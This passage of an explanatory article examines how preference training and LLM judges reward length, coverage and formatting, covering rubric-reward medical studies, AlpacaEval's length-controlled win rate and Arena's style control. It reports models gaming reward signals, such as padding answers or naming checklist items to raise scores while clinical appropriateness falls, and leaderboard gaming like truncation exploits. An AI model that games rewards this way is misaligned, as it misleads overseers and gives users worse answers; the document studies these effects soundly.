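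To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the trained and starting models within each bin. Any gain within a bin must come from something other than a large change in length. On WebGPT, these gains made up only about 2% of the total. That figure is rough because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few bins contained answers from both models. A run with three times the drift penalty had more overlap and gave 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length when training began.

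The heavier penalty also provides a rough check on the formula, which predicts less drift as β rises. With the heavier penalty, the average length after training was 120 tokens instead of 230 on WebGPT, but 250 instead of 257 on Stack and 97 instead of 94 on RLCD. The penalty limits the total change in the policy, not length specifically, so raising it can reduce other changes while barely affecting length.

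The most striking experiment used no reward model at all. Singhal and colleagues gave the policy a score that depended only on how close its answer came to a target length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target}} - 1\right|$$

They then had a panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compare the results with the starting model's answers. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

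| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length score | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length score, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length score did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The simulated raters' own bias towards length may explain part of this, but training on length alone evidently changed something besides the word count. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy's 118-token answers won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers generated without that training gave 141 tokens and won only 48%.

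Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty leads the model to lengthen its answers by adding description rather than repeating itself. Repeating the same sentence is an easy way to reach a target length, but the starting model would rarely do that, so it incurs a larger penalty than writing a more descriptive answer. Consistent with this, when the penalty was removed, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer but won less often.

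A policy rewarded only for length might still add sections on shoes and diet to the answer about running, because new topics are a natural way for a language model to keep writing. Extra scope in a finished plan therefore doesn't show that training rewarded scope. To find out, researchers would have to change the reward or the answer it scores.

### Rewards from a checklist

Some developers now use a rubric reward instead of a reward model for medical advice and other open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer. Each prompt has a checklist of criteria. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Training then reinforces the answers that score above the average for their prompt.

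Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 12,500 medical prompts. Its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. To look for an explanation, the researchers had a language model sort almost 13,000 criteria by what the judge had to check. Presence-based criteria, which are met when something appears in the answer, such as at least three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to absence-based criteria, which are met when the answer leaves something out, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule.

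This imbalance makes sense because an author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence-based criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and these are among the easiest things to add to any answer. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, longer answers met more presence-based criteria, with a correlation of 0.53. There was no such relationship for absence-based criteria.

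The answers' average score for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 out of 7, as rated by three leading models that did not see the checklist. Their scale depended largely on the number of false claims in the whole answer. Answers that met more presence-based criteria made more claims in total (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). Each claim may therefore have been about as reliable as before, but a patient who acted on all of them would still be worse off because more of them were false.

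The same judges raised the completeness score from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. Judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence on the cause is correlational, because they did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

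In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also warn that a model can meet more criteria by writing ever longer reasoning about a sound clip, so they include a length penalty in their reward.

But rubric rewards do not always lengthen answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on checklists for following instructions cut the average answer from 1,097 tokens to 733, while the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports a fall from 683 tokens to 425 with human-written medical rubrics, and to 364 with its own more general ones. These models started with fairly long answers, and some of the criteria may have been easier to meet with a shorter one. The effect seems to depend on the criteria and on how long the model's answers are before training, so rubric rewards probably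 do not simply favour more words.

### Length or coverage?

Length and coverage usually rise together, so longer answers after training are consistent with a reward for either. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by shortening the answers or changing how the reward counts the items.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes experiments of both kinds. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical checklists of roughly 30 criteria each, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score is the share of points it earns on the detailed checklists of HealthBench, a medical test. The appropriateness score is based on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. A language model graded both. On the appropriateness criteria, it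 agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

| Training | Characters | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up one by one | 11,700 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same, with half the length limit | 6,800 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 10,400 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 10,700 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

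Ordinary rubric training raised coverage by 5.5 points but more than halved appropriateness. It also made the answers almost four times as long, but shortening them did little to restore appropriateness. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter and raised appropriateness by only about one point, less than the typical variation between repeated runs.

The last two rows keep the wording of the criteria and change only how they combine into a reward. In the grouped version, an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, so mentioning one item in passing earns nothing by itself. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, although it made the answers only about a tenth shorter. These answers were more appropriate than those from the run with the reduced limit, despite being much longer. If length were the main cause of the loss, they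 should have been less appropriate.

The test doesn't show what would happen at the original length, because even the shortened answers, at 6,800 characters, were more than twice as long as the original model's. A run with a strong drift penalty came closer to that length, with answers of about 4,100 characters and an appropriateness score of 49.3. But its coverage was only 28.4, which suggests that the penalty had prevented most of the learning. Appropriateness may have been preserved because the answers stayed short or because the policy had barely changed.

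More direct evidence comes from edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions. The researchers changed one thing at a time and measured how much each change moved the ordinary rubric reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Add relevant material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
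| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Extra words about the general topic added nothing to the reward, while a bare mention of a listed item added 7.3 points. A reward for coverage would produce this pattern, but a pure reward for length would not. The small penalty for deleting the key advice is more worrying, because an answer could lose its most important sentence, mention one more item, and still score higher. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item changed the reward by −0.3 points, so most of the incentive to merely mention items was gone before training started.

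The paper's example of a user who writes only "My baby has a fever" shows the effect clearly. The model trained with the ordinary rubric replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion requires an emergency referral that is not so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care, so a reply can fail it even if every statement is correct.

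Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what the checklists leave out, while the later researchers attribute it to adding up the criteria. Both explanations are probably right. Adding one criterion that checked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, even though the reward still added up all the criteria. The later researchers' full method, which rewrites each group of criteria as a short description with a condition that makes the whole group fail, reached 36.8. Its answers still averaged 9,800 characters because the reward adds up the group scores, so covering another group still increases it.

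The strength of the optimisation also matters. The researchers separately trained the model to imitate ready-made answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. This selection applies only mild pressure, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. In a repeat of the experiment that used reinforcement learning on the ordinary rubric, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. The comparison isn't exact, since the ready-made answers may simply have been good, but it fits the idea that a rubric can be a reasonable guide to quality until a model is trained hard to satisfy it.

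On a common set of criteria for different kinds of request, appropriateness fell most in medicine, by 28.9 points. It fell by 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing tasks. The researchers have no firm explanation for the rise. A request for a story or an essay may leave more room for extra material than a worried parent's question does.

### What coverage would do to the running plan

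Suppose developers write ten equally weighted criteria for answers to "How do I start running?" Four cover the basics: go out three times a week, alternate jogging with walking, build up gradually, and slow down when breathless. The other six require a mention of shoes, warming up, injuries, diet, sleep and tracking progress. Each criterion is sensible, and none mentions length. The three-sentence answer meets the first four and scores 0.4. The twelve-week programme could meet all ten and score 1.0. It could still score 0.9 if it left out slowing down when breathless, which may be the most useful advice for a first run.

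Suppose the developers respond to complaints by capping answers at sixty words. If the reward depended only on length, all sixty-word answers would score the same. Under the checklist, the policy could keep the basic advice and add, "Buy proper shoes, warm up, watch for shin pain, eat well, sleep eight hours and log every run." That sentence has eighteen words and meets all six remaining criteria. The plan would be short but still have too many subgoals for someone who only asked how to start.

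Grouping the criteria would help more. If the four basics formed one group, a plan that left out the advice about breathlessness would lose the whole group's 0.4 instead of 0.1. A stray mention of diet would score nothing if its group also required useful advice on sleep and tracking. But the policy could still gain by covering that whole group, so the programme might become more coherent without becoming much smaller. The medical results suggest this outcome, but exercise plans are usually less urgent than a baby's fever, and a few extra sections would probably do less harm.

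A reward for coverage explains the programme's scope better than it explains the formatting. In Mahmoud and colleagues' checklists, criteria for style and communication made up 11.3% of the weight, and the model's success on them rose only from 54.2% to 59.9%. The bold phase headings and sleep-logging table may come more from a format bias like the one Zhang and colleagues created with a few hundred training pairs. A single plan could easily reflect both, with its topics coming from the checklist and its headings from the format bias.

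## How do length-controlled win rates work?

Developers often rank finished models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers, so length bias can distort the rankings as well as the training. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. On the benchmark AlpacaEval, this correction removed much of the increase in win rate that came from telling a model to write more. The correction does not adjust for any preference the judge has for bold text and lists, and it does not change what the model writes.

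### A win rate against a fixed opponent

AlpacaEval tests chat models on 805 instructions, most of them simple, such as "How did US states get their names?" The tested model answers every instruction, and a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The software shuffles the order of the two answers because judges can favour whichever comes first. For each pair, the judge's output gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities, as a percentage, is the raw win rate. A run takes less than three minutes and costs under $10, so developers can repeat it often while they work on a model.

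AlpacaEval's developers compared their first GPT-4 judge with crowd workers. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer, the judge chose it 68% of the time and people chose it 64% of the time. When only one answer had a list, the judge chose that answer 69% of the time and people chose it 61% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority of human raters 62.2% of the time, not far below the 65.7% for an individual rater.

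The developers did not correct for the bias at first because people seemed to share it. This was reasonable for comparing a few research models, but a public leaderboard gave other developers a reason to exploit the judge's bias. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how much a model's score could change with the prompt alone. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to "answer with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

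### The formula

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody has those answers, so they estimate the result with a logistic regression. This adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the probability that the judge prefers m is

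$$P = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here logistic(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and it is the same for every instruction.

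In the length term, φ measures how strongly a difference in length affects the judge's choice. Dividing the difference by s expresses it in standard deviations, and tanh makes each further increase count for less. The value of tanh is 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, and it never exceeds 1.

The instruction term accounts for some tasks suiting the baseline better than others. If the baseline is unusually good at coding, most opponents will lose on coding questions, however long their answers are. γ_x represents the difficulty of the instruction, and the two ψ values determine how much that difficulty affects each model.

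To fit the formula, Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction using all 120-plus models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. Each model's φ is therefore estimated from differences between instructions. If a model does better on the questions where its answer is much longer than the baseline's, the regression attributes some of that success to length. If its answers were always longer by about the same amount, the effects of length and quality would be hard to separate.

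The last step sets the length term to zero and averages what remains over all the instructions:

$$\text{Length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \text{average}_x\ \text{logistic}\big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

A length-controlled win rate still behaves like an ordinary win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the second scores 40% against the first. Dividing a win rate by length would lose these properties.

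### A worked example

Suppose the tested model answers "How do I start running?" with the twelve-week programme, which is 300 words longer than the baseline's answer. Suppose also that 300 words is one standard deviation, the model term is −0.4, φ is 1.0, and the instruction term is 0.1. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

With the length term included, the sum is −0.4 + 0.76 + 0.1 = 0.46, which gives the programme a 61% chance of winning. Without it, the sum is −0.3 and the chance is 43%, so the programme was the favourite only because of its length. If it were 600 words longer instead of 300, its uncorrected chance would rise only to 66%, and its corrected chance would still be 43%.

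The 43% is calculated without shortening the programme, on the assumption that an answer of the baseline's length would keep the same general advantage or disadvantage. This is plausible if the extra 300 words are encouragement, but less plausible if they contain the weekly schedule, because a shorter answer would have to leave some of it out.

### How well does the correction work?

Dubois and colleagues repeated their test of concise and verbose prompts on several models. The table gives the win rates in per cent and the gap between the two prompts in points.

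| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: verbose | Raw: gap | Controlled: concise | Controlled: verbose | Controlled: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 6.2 |

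The correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's gap from 41 points to 10 and almost eliminated Mixtral's. Claude 2.1's gap fell only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, but the correction also raised these two models' scores, so their gaps shrank relative to the scores. Across all the models in the test, the relative variation between the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, since a model that tries to be concise can leave out something useful.

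The correction also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. The biggest losses were among open models that had gone through RLHF. The win rate of one Mistral model, trained with DPO and judged on the best of 16 answers to each instruction, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that open models exploited the judge's length bias. It also fits the evidence that training amplifies a preference for length, but a leaderboard can't show whether developers sought longer answers or got them as a side effect.

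The next test compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with length control, but the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so it could be chance. LMSYS, the organisation that created Chatbot Arena, also argued in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) that rank correlation ignores uncertainty in the rankings and does little to penalise mistakes among the top models. On LMSYS's stricter measure of agreement, length-controlled AlpacaEval scored 81.2%, compared with 26.1% for MT-Bench and 89.1% for LMSYS's own automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard.

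Arena's voters also tend to choose longer answers, so matching their ranking doesn't prove that the correction removes the whole effect of length. If the improvement is real, it suggests that length influenced the GPT-4 judge more than it influenced the voters.

Developers could also try to exploit the correction itself. They could cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only the strong ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model would then lose whenever its answer is short and do well whenever the lengths match, so a simple regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the simple version of the correction gave 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty for large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results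 to the model term first. This reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

They also tried two simpler corrections. Calculating separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and then averaging them was far easier to exploit, and truncating answers raised that score by 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference limited the gain from truncation to 3.6 points, but this method was more sensitive to verbose prompts and matched Chatbot Arena slightly less well.

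### Length can carry information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, question whether judges respond to length itself. They divide the quality a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They assume that perceived quality rises with the sum of the two.

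To test this, they had GPT-4 produce different versions of its answers and compared them with its ordinary ones. Answers repeated three times usually lost despite their extra length, and answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers that covered all the relevant aspects thoroughly did better than ordinary ones, and concise answers did worse. The judge's preferences therefore depended on more than length. But three copies of the same text are an obvious fault, so this test doesn't show that the judge would detect ordinary padding.

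An answer can also contain more information without being more useful. Hu and colleagues measure information with conditional entropy, roughly how much the answer contains beyond what the instruction already implies. A section on diet adds information to the running plan whether or not the beginner wants it. A judge that rewards information mass could therefore favour plans that cover too much, even if length itself didn't affect its scores.

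Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length instead of correcting the score afterwards. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five baseline answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, all written by GPT-4. The first has up to 200 words, the second 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline answer in the same length range.

They also asked people to compare the answers. The table shows the win rates of three kinds of GPT-4 answer, first against AlpacaEval's usual baseline and then at matched length.

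| GPT-4's instructions | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled score is unreliable because it differs from people's choices against the usual baseline by 7 to 24 points. This comparison is a little unfair, because the score is meant to predict the result at equal length and so should differ from people's choices between answers of unequal length. It differs from people's choices at matched length by about 6, 2 and 10 points.

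The last of these gaps is still a problem. At matched length, people preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 59% of the time, but the length-controlled score put them just below the baseline. The regression may have removed the value of the extra information along with the effect of the extra words. When answers were matched for length, the judge and people differed by only about one point on each kind of answer.

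The same method gives another estimate of how much preference training improves answers beyond making them longer. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open language model, before and after DPO. Training made the answers about 80 words longer and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points. At matched length, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points, roughly two-thirds to five-sixths as large. Length accounted for much less of the improvement than in the WebGPT experiment by Singhal and colleagues, but that experiment measured gains in a reward model's score, while Hu and colleagues measured a judge's choices.

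Matching answers by length has drawbacks too. A range of 200 words still allows large differences between short answers, and GPT-4 may have to pad or shorten its baseline answers to fit. The bigger drawback for sprawling plans is that AdapAlpaca measures how good an answer is for its length, but not whether that length was sensible. A 900-word running programme only competes with another answer of 800 to 1,000 words, so it can win easily even if three sentences would have been better than both.

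### What stays in the score

Any advantage from bullets and bold headings stays in the length-controlled score, because they barely change an answer's length. AlpacaEval's documentation acknowledges that the metric corrects only for length. Dubois and colleagues note that the formula could include other terms, such as one for lists. LMSYS (2024) applies a similar regression, with terms for headings, bold text and lists, to Chatbot Arena's human votes.

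The correction deals with scope only indirectly. Extra subgoals usually need extra words, so correcting for length also removes some of the benefit of adding them. But a short plan can still touch on many topics, like the sixty-word answer about running, and any credit the judge gives for coverage stays in the score.

The correction also comes too late to change the model, so a model that falls eight places on the leaderboard will still give a beginner the twelve-week programme. As Ayyagari (2026) notes in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the correction adjusts the overall win rate but not the judge's individual verdicts. If developers use those verdicts as preference data, the length bias enters training unless they also correct the reward.

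A leaderboard can still influence models through the developers who compete on it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, acknowledges that its developers used the length-controlled score and had an incentive to maximise it, even though they didn't love the style of the models that scored well. They mention bold text, lists and too many emojis, which length control does not adjust for.

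### AlpacaEval in 2026

AlpacaEval's public leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024, according to Klu's online guide *What is AlpacaEval?*, so it includes no leading models from 2025 or 2026. The highest length-controlled score, 86.46%, belongs to NullModel, which its creators designed to show that the benchmark could be gamed. The software has offered GPT-4.1 as an optional judge since August 2025, but scores from different judges are not comparable.

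Researchers still use the test itself. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a paper on preference learning, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. Ayyagari ran AlpacaEval on newer models with three newer judges, and all three gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B a higher raw win rate than Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's answers were 43% shorter on average. When Ayyagari used only the prompts where a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, two of the three judges ranked Claude higher. All three judges also ranked the smaller Qwen3-Next-80B above Qwen3-235B, a surprising result that length didn't explain, since it held under both of Ayyagari's length corrections.

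Whether a correction is needed may depend on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, but cautions that results could differ with other tasks or instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the judges it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked down filler but still rewarded answers that were more complete, which fits Hu and colleagues' distinction between length and information.

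Some newer rubric-based evaluations also adjust for length. *NoeVera* (2026) estimates each system's score at a common length of 1,240 words, but this changed scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not change the rankings. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports scores with and without length adjustment for ten models on 1,217 open-ended medical scenarios. Neither adjustment accounts for markup, so if the graders have a format bias, it remains in the adjusted scores.

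## What does style control on public leaderboards show?

AlpacaEval's length correction adjusts an LLM judge's verdicts. Style control applies a similar correction to human votes, for markup as well as length. On Arena, a voting site, longer answers have a moderate advantage, while headings, lists and bold type add very little of their own. On a second leaderboard, from the data company Scale AI, users also favour length and formatting. Both rankings rely on votes between answers that differ in content as well as style, so the correction may remove some real merit along with the bias.

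### How Arena adds style to its ranking

Arena launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, an LMSYS project, and later became a company called LMArena before taking its current name. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before the site reveals the models' names. To produce its ordinary ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes, giving each model the score that best explains its wins and losses.

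LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a version with extra terms for style. In the notation used above for AlpacaEval, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

$$P = \text{logistic}\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big)$$

Here θ is a model's score, z_k measures how much more of style feature k there is in A's answer than in B's, and w_k is the weight voters seem to give that feature. The 2024 version has four features: length in tokens (words or parts of words) and the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements.

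The regression estimates the scores and the weights together, and it can separate them because the same models are compared many times with different gaps in length. If models generally do better in the comparisons where their answers are longer, the regression gives length a positive weight and attributes part of their success to it. The style-controlled leaderboard then ranks models by θ alone, as if every pair of answers had the same style.

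AlpacaEval's correction fits a separate length effect for each model, but Arena uses the same weights for all models. Arena's correction therefore assumes that extra length helps a model that pads its answers as much as one that adds useful information.

To measure a gap in style, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total:

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

This gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The difference is 20 tokens both times, but the second counts 17 times as much because one answer is twice as long as the other. If the twelve-week running programme has 600 tokens and the three sentences have 60, the ratio is 540/660, or 0.82, and it can't exceed 1 however long the programme gets.

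If the rival answer has no headings, the same formula gives a ratio of 1 whether a plan has one heading or ten. The regression therefore can't distinguish a lightly formatted plan from one with a heading every few lines when the rival answer is plain text.

### The ranking changes of 2024

When LMSYS introduced style control, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the overall ranking. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks and Claude refused slightly too many requests. The table shows some models' ranks under each control.

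| Model | No control | Length only | Markup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With both controls, GPT-4o-mini fell five places and Grok-2-mini fell twelve, while Claude 3 Opus rose six. A version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT stayed first. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and only moved from fourth to third on the harder prompts, although LMSYS also described it as rising substantially.

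Length can be a proxy for other things, such as whether Claude refused to answer. A refusal is usually short, and a visitor who wanted an answer will usually vote against it. Part of the advantage of longer answers could therefore come from a dislike of refusals. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as a possible extra feature, but doesn't include them among the four it chose.

### How much is extra length worth?

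*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) gives newer weights from a regression that also included tone and emojis. The last column below shows each 2025 weight as the chance that an answer with one more unit of that feature wins, when the two models have equal scores and the answers are otherwise alike in style.

| Feature | Weight, 2024 | Weight, 2025 | Chance of winning, 2025 |
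|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 50.3% |

The conversion uses the logistic curve, so for length it is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2381)). The size of a unit is less certain. LMSYS calls the ratio "normalized" without defining the term, but explains that normalising makes the weights comparable. This is usually done by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, so one unit is very probably one standard deviation of the ratio, not one token or one extra heading.

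This makes it hard to express the advantage as a number of words. Suppose one standard deviation is a ratio of one-third, meaning one answer is twice as long as the other. The twelve-week programme, with its ratio of 0.82, would then be about 2.5 standard deviations longer than the three sentences and would have a 64% chance of winning on length alone. Making the programme even longer could raise that chance to only 67%, because the ratio can't exceed 1.

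In these figures, length has eight times the weight of headings and almost four times the weight of headings, lists and bold combined. An answer with one more unit of each kind of markup would win only 51.6% of the time. The balance between length and markup was similar in 2024, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found the style weights fairly stable over time.

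Markup looks much more important when the regression leaves out length. In the 2024 data, the three markup weights added up to 0.211 without length and 0.074 with it. Longer answers tend to contain more markup, so when length is left out, the markup weights also pick up the effect of length. Many voters who choose an answer full of headings may be choosing it because it is longer.

A small average weight can still matter for a particular model, because the effect on its score also depends on how unusual its style is. In the 2024 table, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, and to 10th when it controlled for both length and markup.

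Differences in setup may explain why lists have only a weak effect on Arena, while Bharadwaj and colleagues found a strong preference for structure. Their experiment compared versions of the same answer and told people to pay attention to formatting. On Arena, the two answers come from different models, both often contain lists already, and nobody tells voters what to look for.

These preferences could still produce strong habits in a trained model. Suppose a reward model learned the 2025 length weight exactly, and a policy started out equally likely to write a long answer or a short one, with the two differing by one unit of length. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^2.381, or about 11, so the policy would write long answers 92% of the time. One more unit of all three kinds of markup would raise the share of formatted answers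 only from 50% to 65%. If developers trained only on votes like Arena's, most of the pressure towards sprawling plans would come from the preference for length.

### Tone, emojis and Llama 4

Chen and colleagues also tested whether cheerful answers gained votes. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to sort each chatbot's tone into five categories from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's messages and the mood of the topic. They then added the tone categories and the number of emojis to the regression.

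Very positive answers had a weight of 0.0285 and neutral ones −0.0258, so voters mildly favoured enthusiasm over a flat tone. Emojis had a weight close to zero, at −0.0039. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, strongly preferred emojis in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, although those tests compared the same answer with and without them. When Chen and colleagues did not control for length and markup, the weight for very positive answers rose to 0.0419, so these answers probably also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

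The uncorrected differences look larger. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures are not adjusted for which model wrote each answer, and stronger models may also be more positive. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and are pleased when it does.

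With all the controls applied, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama entry is especially relevant because LMArena confirmed that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the version that Meta had made public.

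We would expect this fall if tuning a model for votes makes its answers longer, more formatted or more enthusiastic. The fall doesn't show which of these changed most, how much Meta's tuning also improved the content, or what rewards Meta used.

### Which controls does Arena use in 2026?

Arena's default text ranking in late 2026 very probably uses style control. The best evidence is an August 2025 entry in the *Leaderboard Changelog*, where Arena announced that its search leaderboard, for models that look things up online, would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry because style had different effects there. Arena would not have needed to announce this if ordinary Bradley–Terry had already been the default everywhere.

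Later pages fit this reading. Arena's *FAQ* says the company uses Bradley–Terry partly because it can take extra features into account, "which we use for style control". In *Text style control is out of sync*, a discussion on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the user andreferretti reported that a model in the top ten on Arena's website was missing from the published data. An Arena employee then updated the data. The thread's title suggests that andreferretti was comparing the website with the style-controlled table.

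Arena publishes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, so readers can compare the rankings. Controls for tone and emojis do not appear to have become part of the default. Chen and colleagues planned to extend sentiment control to all categories, but the changelog, which runs to October 26, 2026, has no entry adding it to the main ranking.

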